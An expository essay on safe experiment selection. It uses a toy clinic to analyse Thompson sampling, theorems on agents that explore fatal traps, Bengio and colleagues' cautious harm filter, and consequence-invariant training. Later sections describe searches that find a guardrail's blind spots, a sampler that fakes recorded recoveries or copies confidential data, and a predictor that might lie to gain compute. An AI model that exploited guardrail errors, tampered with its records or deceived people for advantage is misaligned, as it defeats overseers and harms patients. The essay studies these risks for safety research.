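| Long-horizon planner (runs E) | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform choice | 0.20 | 4% |
| In proportion to information gain | 0.35 | 7% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.50 | 10% |

The experiment generator's chance of picking A rises from its earlier 0.20, because an epidemic would prove h3 and its absence would exclude h3. This raises the information gain of A from 0.53 to 1.12 bits. The planner, which has the most agency of the five, never causes an epidemic, because it tests first and gives A only if the cause is h1. This caution depends on its payoff function including the epidemic. Thompson sampling has the same payoff function but still risks an epidemic. It is the most dangerous rule in the table, even though it hardly pursues cures as measured by its goal-directedness score against the first patient's average payoff, which falls from 0.05 to −0.22.

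The regret bound isn't very reassuring either. It was derived for payoffs that differ by at most 1, and they now differ by up to 101, so the bound is 101 times as large. With this larger bound, Thompson sampling is guaranteed to beat always giving D only after more than 200,000 patients. The bound also assumes that later cures can make up for an epidemic, which would be false if the epidemic closed the clinic.

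### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, allow for mistakes of this kind. Their environments can change over time, have hidden states and contain traps from which the agent cannot recover. They assume only that the true environment is on a countable list and has a positive prior probability. Their algorithm is the multi-step version of Thompson sampling, and it keeps each drawn environment until nearly all of the discounted reward is behind it. (Discounting means that later rewards count for less.) They prove that

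average of [ V\*(history) − V(history) ] → 0 as time goes on.

V is the algorithm's expected discounted reward from its present position, and V\* is the best policy's expected discounted reward from the same position. The average is over the possible histories.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the result by sorting the environments on the list into three groups. The best policy for some of them also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of these loses little reward. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give, and this becomes clear when the algorithm draws one and tries its policy. The rest predict less, and they lose probability as better rewards come in.

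The guarantee is weak because V\* is also measured from the agent's present position. If the clinic has closed for good, no policy can earn anything from then on, so Thompson sampling counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. They add that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, "because they might contain hidden treasure". To show that average regret falls to zero, they also assume recoverability and some conditions on the discounting. Recoverability means that an agent that has followed the worst policy can switch to the best one and still obtain almost the full value, with a shortfall that shrinks to zero over time.

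Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turn the remark about traps into two theorems in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Both theorems concern agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and both assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever.

- An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap between V\* and V goes to zero with probability 1. For such an agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.
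- An agent is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over time, goes to zero with probability 1. For such an agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable policy would cause the event within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. It is *regularly* accessible if that situation occurs in a positive share of all time steps. Here, the event is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because an agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many others. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital where pens are not allowed.

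The proof uses imaginary environments. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button nine times, with bad results. One computable environment is exactly like the real one until the tenth press, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits this environment as well as the real one. An agent that never pressed the button again would do badly there, so it would not be optimal in every computable environment. The same argument applies after any number of presses, so an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must keep pressing. If each press destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

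Whether this covers Thompson sampling is less clear than Cohen and colleagues suggest. The strong theorem doesn't apply, because Leike and colleagues construct an example in which Thompson sampling infinitely often takes a detour that loses reward, so the gap never settles at zero. The weak theorem requires weak asymptotic optimality, and Cohen and colleagues cite Leike and colleagues as having shown that Thompson sampling has this property. But Leike and colleagues proved that the gap vanishes on average over histories. They note that in general neither property implies the other, and they explicitly leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, so the citation doesn't establish that the weak theorem applies.

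The conclusion may well hold for Thompson sampling anyway. The environment with the rewarding tenth press makes the same predictions as the true one until that press, so the data cannot lower its probability relative to the true one. The chance that Thompson sampling picks this environment at a new draw therefore doesn't shrink toward zero, and when it does pick it, it presses the button if the predicted reward is worth the wait. Leike and colleagues use this reasoning in their example, and Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling keeps trying everything, even without the assumption about heaven.

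The argument only works if the hypotheses include such environments. The clinic's three hypotheses do not, so Thompson sampling would never choose an option that is deadly under all three. A general scientific predictor is at greater risk. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests representing hypotheses as computer programs of any size, which would include very strange ones. The theorems don't specify how long it would take to draw a fatal hypothesis, and because such hypotheses would have tiny prior probabilities, the wait could be far longer than any real series of experiments.

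Cohen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 for ever. Over 20 runs, Thompson sampling and two agents that explore for information kept exploring and soon fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, did better. It lets a trusted mentor act whenever there is much to learn and otherwise maximizes expected reward. The mentor in this test knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, and it took about 7 per cent of Mentee's steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never hands over control. In the clinic, Mentee would leave experiments to a doctor. The exploration would then be as safe as the doctor, but Mentee could still make a fatal mistake when acting on its own beliefs.

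Cohen and colleagues point out that a full planner, meaning a Bayes-optimal agent, may also decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. They consider this behaviour reasonable, though it is one reason the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

### Bounding the harm

A filter can add caution without a planner. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose one that checks each action against the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. Harm is an event that either happens or does not, and every hypothesis gives it a probability for each action. The filter works as follows:

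1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top down. Keep each hypothesis whose own probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including itself.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the kept hypotheses gives for the proposed action.
4. Block the action if that number is above a chosen threshold.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

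P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ highest P(harm | h) among the kept hypotheses h,

provided that α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis).

The proof depends on how far the posterior probability of the true hypothesis can fall. Data can be misleading for a while, but the expected value of 1 divided by this probability never rises, so the probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. If it stays above that level, it also stays above α. Since the running total is never more than 1, the true hypothesis is then always among those kept, and the maximum over the kept hypotheses is at least the true risk.

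In the clinic, h3 has a prior of 0.2. α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for the guarantee to hold with probability 0.95 whichever cause is true. The filter then keeps all three hypotheses at the start. The highest probability of an epidemic from A is 1, under h3, so the filter blocks A at any threshold below 1. A filter that used the average probability of harm, 0.2, would let A through if the threshold were 0.25. A filter that used only the hypothesis drawn by Thompson sampling would never block A, because every draw that leads to A also implies that A is safe.

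Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It uses the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. After enough data, the true risk is never higher than the risk under this hypothesis, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution also fails when an experimenter uses earlier results to choose each experiment. The bound with the kept hypotheses does not rely on it.

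Both guarantees require a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one. In the clinic, if D were harmful under a fourth cause that nobody had listed, the filter would still approve D. Bengio considers missing hypotheses the most serious error in an approximate posterior, because a network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability will almost never generate it, so the mistake will go undetected. He hopes to reduce the problem by including every theory in the scientific literature that fits the data. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft posted online, argues that nobody can verify that the truth is on the list without already knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to provide. The objection seems right for open-ended science, but experts may be able to make a reasonable list for a narrow task,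 such as a dosing study on a well-understood drug.

The size of the prior causes another difficulty. Bengio suggests giving each hypothesis a prior that halves with every additional bit needed to describe it. A true hypothesis 100 bits long would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. The filter would keep so many hypotheses that, for almost any action, at least one would probably predict harm.

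This trade-off appears in the paper's only experiment. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the run ends. This imitates cases in which the same thing produces both reward and harm. The agent chooses by the exponential rule applied to average rewards, not by Thompson sampling. Bengio and colleagues compared several filters over 10,000 runs for each setting, including one based on average harm and one given the true hypothesis.

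The cautious filter blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like the filter based on average harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guarantee that holds with probability 0.95 would require α below about 0.00005 here, well inside the range where the agent can hardly act. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious filter to plain averaging, at least when the posterior is exact and the hypotheses start out equally probable.

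### Blocking first, then sampling

The clinic can combine the filter with Thompson sampling by removing A from the options before each draw. A draw of h1 then leads to D, the best remaining treatment under h1. Draws of h2 and h3 lead to B and C as before. The first patient therefore receives D with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The expected payoff is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.46,

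compared with −9.6 for Thompson sampling without the filter. An epidemic is now impossible unless the filter later releases A by mistake.

Blocking A slows learning, especially about h1. In the original table, the first patient's treatment yielded 0.42 bits on average. With A blocked, it yields 0.15, because half of the draws lead to D. If the cause is h1, the clinic draws h1 more often as evidence for it builds up, and so ends up giving nearly everyone D, as the greedy rule does.

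The filter would stop blocking A once h3 became improbable enough, and two failures of C would be enough for that. After one failure, the probability of h3 is 0.027, which still keeps A blocked. But Thompson sampling now gives C to only about one patient in 37, so it rarely tests h3 again.

The test E would resolve this with one patient, but Thompson sampling never runs it, with or without the filter. Some of the other rules do. With A blocked, the experiment generator picks E with probability 0.70. Information-directed sampling picks E because its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.35, against 0.48 for B and 0.59 for C. If the test shows h1, the filter allows A for the second patient. A cautious filter therefore works better with a rule that gives up some reward for information, provided that a safe test exists. If the only informative experiment is the dangerous one, the clinic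 must either take the risk or remain uncertain about which hypothesis is true.

### Searching past a filter

So far the filter has checked only five options. Real filters make mistakes, and a search over many candidates can find those mistakes. Suppose a program chooses from ten million laboratory protocols, of which 100,000 are harmful, and the filter wrongly passes one in a thousand of the harmful ones, or about 100. If the program picks at random from the protocols that pass, it will choose a harmful one about once in 100,000 times.

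Suppose that the features that make a protocol harmful also tend to raise its score, so that the 1,000 highest-scoring protocols are all harmful. The program goes down the ranking and takes the first protocol that passes the filter. The chance that the filter misses at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The filter is as accurate as before, but the search has turned a negligible risk into a likely one. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. A program trained on the filter's past decisions could learn which harmful protocols it tends to miss, which would raise the risk further.

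Every draw in Thompson sampling starts a search of this kind, and each new hypothesis produces a new ranking. The generator proposed for the Scientist AI has the same problem to the extent that its scores are sharpened. Its guardrail comes after the generator, so the system is likely to carry out an experiment that has a high information gain and whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

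Records of harm provide another loophole. The hypothesis that a variable stands for harm and the hypothesis that it stands for *recorded* harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If an action disables the recording, the data will then favour the second hypothesis, under which unrecorded harm does not count. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the filter keeps both hypotheses until the first failure. If tampering is also harmful under the hypothesis about actual harm, the filter can block the first attempt to disable the recording. It must block that attempt, because afterwards the data will favour the wrong hypothesis.

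In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that a clever policy trained separately from its guardrail could find cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposed that the predictor estimate a confidence interval for each probability, and that the system reject any action whose estimate was unreliable. He also proposed training the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network answering different kinds of questions, so that training never pushes the policy towards cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

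Confidence intervals would help with errors the predictor can detect. But the network has to estimate the intervals too, and a search could find candidates where the harm estimate is wrong but the interval is narrow. Bengio says he has a recipe for training these estimates, but that his formal guarantees don't depend on them and come from a separate argument about how the predictor is trained. Joint training removes the independent opponent, which is an advantage over adding a guardrail to somebody else's agent. It would still have to keep the policy away from errors the guardrail can't detect.

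None of this had been tested at the time of the interview. Bengio described the agent version as the next step after the guardrail and said that his team still needed to demonstrate the approach on a small scale. The slot-machine experiment is not a substitute for that demonstration, because its agent chose among ten options and was not trained to get past the filter. A useful test would run a strong search over millions of candidates and measure how often the ones it selects are harmful despite a low estimated risk and a narrow interval.

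The reply is also harder to apply when the system is choosing experiments. A system that rejects every action with an unreliable harm estimate will reject many experiments in unfamiliar territory, which are often the most informative. In the clinic, A has the second-highest information gain because nobody knows whether it is safe. A laboratory could relax the rule for experiments it can contain, such as a reaction in a sealed vessel, but somebody must then judge whether the containment will hold, which is another prediction of harm.

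## When results are fed back to the predictor

A laboratory rarely stops after one experiment. It predicts the possible outcomes, chooses an experiment, runs it, records the result, updates or retrains the predictor on the longer record, and repeats the cycle. The predictor only returns probabilities, and the code that chooses the experiment may be a few lines long, but the whole cycle may still be an agent because it can do things that none of its parts can do alone.

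### What the closed cycle can do

Suppose the cause of the outbreak is h1, and the supplier swaps A and B again, this time without telling anyone. The bottle marked B now cures nine patients in ten, and the bottle marked A only two in ten. If the clinic runs Thompson sampling but never updates the posterior, it keeps giving the bottle marked A to half its patients. If it feeds every result back, the failures of the bottle marked A and the successes of the bottle marked B raise the probability of h2, under which B works eight times in ten. After enough patients, the clinic gives nearly everyone the bottle marked B, which is the better treatment, even though it wrongly believes the cause is h2.

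The clinic adapts to the swap only if results are fed back to the predictor. It then adapts even though the predictor stores nothing between queries and nobody has changed the code. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it adapts when its actions have different consequences. The closed cycle meets this test because it includes the record of results.

The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI warns that the system becomes an agent if somebody repeatedly acts on its answers about how to reach a goal and feeds back what happened. But it presents the research cycle, in which people run the suggested experiments and add the results to the data, as the normal way to use the system. In both cases, the system's outputs lead to actions whose effects shape its later outputs.

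The research cycle seeks information, while the other cycle pursues a goal chosen by a user, but gaining information is also an objective. The research cycle also involves people, who can refuse an experiment. This is a strong check when they perform ten experiments a month, but a much weaker one when a robotic laboratory performs thousands a day and people only approve them in batches.

The proposal has two safeguards against unintended agency. First, the predictor has no memory between queries, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. But a scaffold that copies the record of results into every query gives the predictor a memory of everything the cycle has done. Second, queries can describe a world in which the system's own computation plays no part. A question about how the outbreak will develop then means how it would develop if nobody saw the answer, so no answer can be useful for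 its effects. This protects the forecasts used to choose an experiment, but not the choice itself, which is useful only if somebody acts on it.

### Training that ignores consequences

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on how the predictor is trained. They require consequence invariance, which means that training must not favour or penalize a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own published answers. Training penalizes a forecast for departing from the posterior, but not for leading to an unwelcome event.

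The requirement matters because accuracy alone does not always determine the answer. Imagine that a predictor publishes the probability that a medical trial will find enough volunteers. If the published number is above a half, people are encouraged to join and the trial fills up with probability 0.9. If the number is lower, people stay away and the probability is 0.2. Publishing 0.9 would be accurate, and so would publishing 0.2, because both satisfy

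q = P(the trial fills up | the system publishes q).

A predictor that could choose between publishing 0.9 and 0.2 would decide whether the trial goes ahead. Bengio and colleagues therefore train the predictor to answer a separate question for each number the system might publish, and each question has only one correct answer. The scaffold then chooses which number to publish, using explicit rules that people can audit.

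They also define consequence invariance formally, by relabelling future events in ways that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future toss of a fair coin. A training process is consequence-invariant if such a relabelling makes no difference to it. A process that favoured predictors whose answers lead to heads would not be consequence-invariant, because after the swap it would have to favour predictors whose answers lead to tails.

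One of their examples shows how much this rules out. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and it moves right with whatever probability the predictor publishes, within the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Any probability in that range becomes correct once published, so the predictor can steer the marker and still be accurate. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor that publishes 0.75 for a step to the right at position −3 must publish 0.25 at position +3. Driving the marker to +5 from either side would require 0.75 at both positions, so an invariant predictor can't do it.

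It could still drive the marker to 0, because that target is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. They impose the formal condition on the training process rather than on each predictor, because an imperfect predictor can break a symmetry through ordinary errors. They also concede that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

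### How likely a dangerous predictor is

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so it could stop at a predictor whose errors happen to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

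P(the current predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined by sorting all possible predictors into groups with nearly the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network's weights are still random, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If one predictor in 10¹² is dangerous at every level of loss and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁹. The proof uses C × R as an upper limit on the share of dangerous predictors in each group after training, then averages over the groups.

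The hard part is showing that C and R are small. The argument for C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. R is argued to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In an idealized version, a predictor answers d queries, the harm depends on m of them, and the errors point in a random direction in the d-dimensional space of answers. Those m queries then account for m/d of the squared error on average. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, that share is 1 per cent, and the formula in the paper gives a probability below 10⁻³¹³ that it reaches 10 per cent.

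But a real network's errors don't point in random directions, because a single false belief, such as that a certain solvent is harmless, can make every answer about that solvent wrong in the same way. The paper acknowledges that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely without changing its loss. Bengio and colleagues can't calculate C or R for a real network. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss, which could refute a claim that R is small but could not prove it.

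The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so it doesn't count a hazard that doesn't show up in the data. It separately assumes that even a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, which is a demanding assumption for a research cycle. If a guardrail accepts any experiment that raises the odds of a disaster by up to 1 per cent, and the effects accumulate in full, a thousand experiments could multiply the odds by about 21,000, turning a risk of one in a million into a risk of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed budget of risk among the releases, but leave the details to future work.

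Their guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That may be true for a proposed experiment on a chemical, which can wait, but not in the clinic, where a patient who receives nothing may die. There, the scaffold would need a safe default such as treatment D.

### From one training run to the next

Each training run in this design uses a fixed dataset. Later observations of what happened after the system published its answers can only enter the larger dataset of a later run, so completing the research cycle requires another training run. In the formal model, a version's own published answers can't be among the causes of the data it trains on, but the answers of earlier versions can.

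If the theorem's conditions held in each of a hundred runs, the probability that any of them produced a dangerous predictor would be at most a hundred times the bound for one run. In the example above, the bound would rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. The problem is meeting those conditions, which require the data to be a neutral record that nobody has selected to steer the predictor. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and do not analyse a series in which earlier versions help to choose the data for later ones.

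Management decisions can also reintroduce selection by consequences. Suppose a laboratory trains two versions of the predictor, uses each for six months, and keeps the one whose experiments led to more discoveries. Neither training run contains a forbidden signal, but the choice rewards the kept version for what its answers brought about. The paper rules out choosing among saved versions by their errors after deployment, and the same reasoning applies here. A company that compares its products by their results would do this routinely. To keep the predictor consequence-invariant, it would have to compare versions on fixed data instead.

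The experiment sampler is part of the scaffold, where the paper allows choices based on predicted consequences if they follow explicit, audited criteria. Thompson sampling by completing the record of outcomes meets this standard fairly easily, because its payoff function and search are short pieces of code. The generator proposed in 2025 is harder to audit. People can inspect the formula for its score, but the trained network may favour experiments for reasons the formula does not show.

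Even a fully audited sampler is outside the theorem's scope, because Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds from their paper. LawZero repeats this restriction in its announcement and describes agentic extensions as a current direction of research. For an experiment sampler, the theorem therefore supports only the conclusion that, if its assumptions hold, a hidden aim in the predictor is unlikely to distort the probabilities the sampler uses.

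### When self-chosen data are sound

Training a predictor on experiments it helped to choose does not bias its conclusions if the updating is exactly Bayesian and each choice depends only on the recorded data and on chance. Given the earlier record, each choice then has the same probability under every hypothesis. That probability cancels in Bayes' rule, so only the outcomes count as evidence, as in the posterior of Ortega and Braun. Thompson sampling meets the condition on choices because it makes a random draw from a posterior computed from the record. The experiment generator also meets it, provided that its training uses only the record and chance. The clinic may even stop as soon as one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.95. If its prior and its predictions are correct, that hypothesis will be true in at least 95 per cent of such cases.

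The condition fails when a choice depends on something that nobody recorded. Treatment D helps 60 per cent of patients on average, but it might help 90 per cent of mild cases and only 30 per cent of severe ones. If a doctor overrides some of the sampler's choices and gives D only to patients who look well, the record will show a success rate of 90 per cent. A predictor that has no information about how the doctor chose will predict the same rate for everyone. Recording how ill each patient was would fix this.

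Lost results cause a similar error. If half of the patients on a treatment recover but the staff record only half of the failures, the success rate in the data is 67 per cent. The choice of treatment was sound, but whether a result was recorded depended on the result itself.

When a predictor's estimates return to it as data, it can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable and the data favour the first by nine to one, so the predictor correctly gives it a probability of 0.9. Somebody publishes this estimate, and it enters the next dataset along with the original data. If a later version treats the estimate as an independent expert's opinion, it will multiply the odds by nine again and reach 81 to one, or a probability of 0.988. Bengio and colleagues would record the estimate as a claim with a named source and a date, separate from direct measurements.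 The next version could then recognize that the claim adds nothing to the original data, but it would still have to learn to do so.

Their model also includes a variable that records which observation was selected at each step, so the posterior can account for the selection. They require the data to eventually reveal everything about how the world works that observation could reveal. Data from a clinic that always gives D do not meet this requirement. Thompson sampling will identify the cause in the clinic, but in general it collects only the information that helps it find the best action.

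Approximate training creates a further difficulty. A neural network is trained to reduce its average error on the data it has, so it is most accurate where experiments cluster, and the choice of experiments affects what it gets wrong. For example, suppose the yield of a reaction at dose x is 4x − x², and the predictor can fit only straight lines. Trained on doses 0 and 1, where the yields are 0 and 3, it predicts a yield of 12 at dose 4, where the true yield is 0. Trained on doses 0 and 4, it predicts 0 everywhere and misses the peak at dose 2.

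A chooser looking for high yields will try dose 4 in the first case and discover the mistake. In the second case, the predictions give no reason to try dose 2. Repeatedly choosing experiments for their predicted yield therefore tends to correct overestimates sooner than underestimates. Retraining on the new data does not fix this, because the data that would reveal an underestimate are missing.

In their accuracy argument, Bengio and colleagues expect such confident mistakes to become rare with enough training, but not to disappear, among the queries the system actually receives. They compare the remaining mistakes to the failures of established theories when experiments reach untested conditions. An experiment sampler tends to select such conditions, so it sends the predictor more of the queries on which the predictor is least reliable.

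### Incentives to tamper

The choice of score also determines which shortcuts are rewarded. Two new options for the clinic illustrate this. Option G copies confidential test results from a neighbouring hospital, which reveal the cause as surely as test E does. Option H enters a recovery in the patient's file without treating anyone. Neither option cures the patient. Both are added to the original table, which does not include the epidemic.

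| Rule | Chance of G | Chance of H |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to information gain | 0.36 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, paid for actual recoveries | 0 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, paid for recorded recoveries | 0 | 1 |

The generator values G as highly as E because both provide 1.49 bits. If its score also accounts for harm to patients and G leaves no patient untreated, G scores higher. The score rewards gaining information and includes no penalty for breaking a rule to get it. Thompson sampling never takes G, because G has no payoff under any hypothesis. But if its payoff function counts entries in the file, H is the best action under every hypothesis, so Thompson sampling takes H whichever hypothesis it draws. If the false entries record that the patients received A, they also enter the next dataset as evidence for h1.

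Information gain, if calculated accurately, does not reward faking a result. A rigged test that always reports h1 has zero gain because its report is already predictable. Manipulation is a greater danger when the score measures uncertainty about future events instead of fixed facts, because the experiment can change those events. For example, the clinic could eliminate its uncertainty about next month's admissions by closing, but this would reveal nothing about the cause of the outbreak. Scoring only uncertainty about facts that the experiment cannot change removes this incentive, but not the incentive to take G.

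In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes a more extreme version of the same problem. A predictor trained to maximize its accuracy over the whole future could gain by lying now, if the lie led people to give it more computing power. It could also gain by making the world simpler to predict, even by getting people to kill one another. He proposes training the predictor only to explain past data, which gives it no reward for either. This removes the incentive from the predictor's own training, but not from a separate sampler whose score depends on future uncertainty.

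The 2025 proposal bans experiments that tamper with the system's source of information, but the ban works only if somebody recognizes those experiments. G would pass a guardrail that predicts only physical injury, so the definition of harm would have to include breaches of confidentiality. For Thompson sampling, the comparable task is to define the payoff function in terms of recoveries rather than records of them, and then to check the records independently.

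### An agent built from questions

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raises the worry that a predictor that never experiments might be at a permanent disadvantage. Bengio responds that making the best predictions from the available data requires no experiments, and that finding the experiments that would reduce uncertainty most is a separate problem. He says a system built on top of a good predictor could recommend informative experiments and use a guardrail to avoid harm. He accepts that this enters "the realm of agentic systems".

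His plan for such systems is to define a policy by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the version of the clinic where A can start an epidemic, the user's goal might be that the next patient recovers and the safety goal that no epidemic follows. The predictor returns 0.48 for A and 0.60 for D, so the clinic gives D, as it would under the greedy rule. If the user's goal is to learn the cause from the next patient, the predictor returns 1 for E. If the goal is to cure 80 of the next hundred patients, the predictions have to take later choices into account, and the result is a planner. The method can thus produce different kinds of agent, depending on the user's goal.

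Even when a single question asks for the probability that an experiment will reach the user's goal without doing harm, the scaffold still needs a guardrail with its own threshold for harm. For example, an experiment that reaches the goal in 95 cases out of 100, but does harm in 4 of those, has a combined probability of 0.91. A harmless alternative that reaches the goal in 80 cases has a probability of 0.80. Choosing the highest probability selects the harmful experiment, because harm and failure to reach the goal lower the probability equally. Bengio also includes a guardrail in the design, though he regards even this as partly agentic, since it decides whether to release an answer.

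Wiblin mentions the criticism that, under the original plan, it would be too easy to turn an oracle (a system that only answers questions) into an agent. Someone could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the most likely one. Bengio agrees that his policy would work much like this, but argues that it can keep the predictor's safety properties if training stops the policy from exploiting errors in the guardrail.

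Some of those properties can carry over. The agent's forecasts of harm can remain honest, and its goal is a sentence that anyone can read. Consequence invariance cannot apply to the whole system in the same form, because a policy selects actions for their consequences. In the April interview, Bengio says the same kind of mathematics also makes the agentic version extremely unlikely to achieve a harmful goal that is hard to reach. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues proves its bound only for the predictor and lists safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work, so his claim about the agentic version still needs a published proof or a test.

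If a few lines of code turn a predictor into an agent, anyone with access to the predictor can write those lines and leave out the guardrail, including people who have no interest in safety. Bengio concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview that somebody could remove the guardrail, or tell the system to fend for itself, and that this would be as dangerous as an unintended loss of control. He does not think technical safety is enough, so he wants international agreements on how countries develop and use advanced AI.
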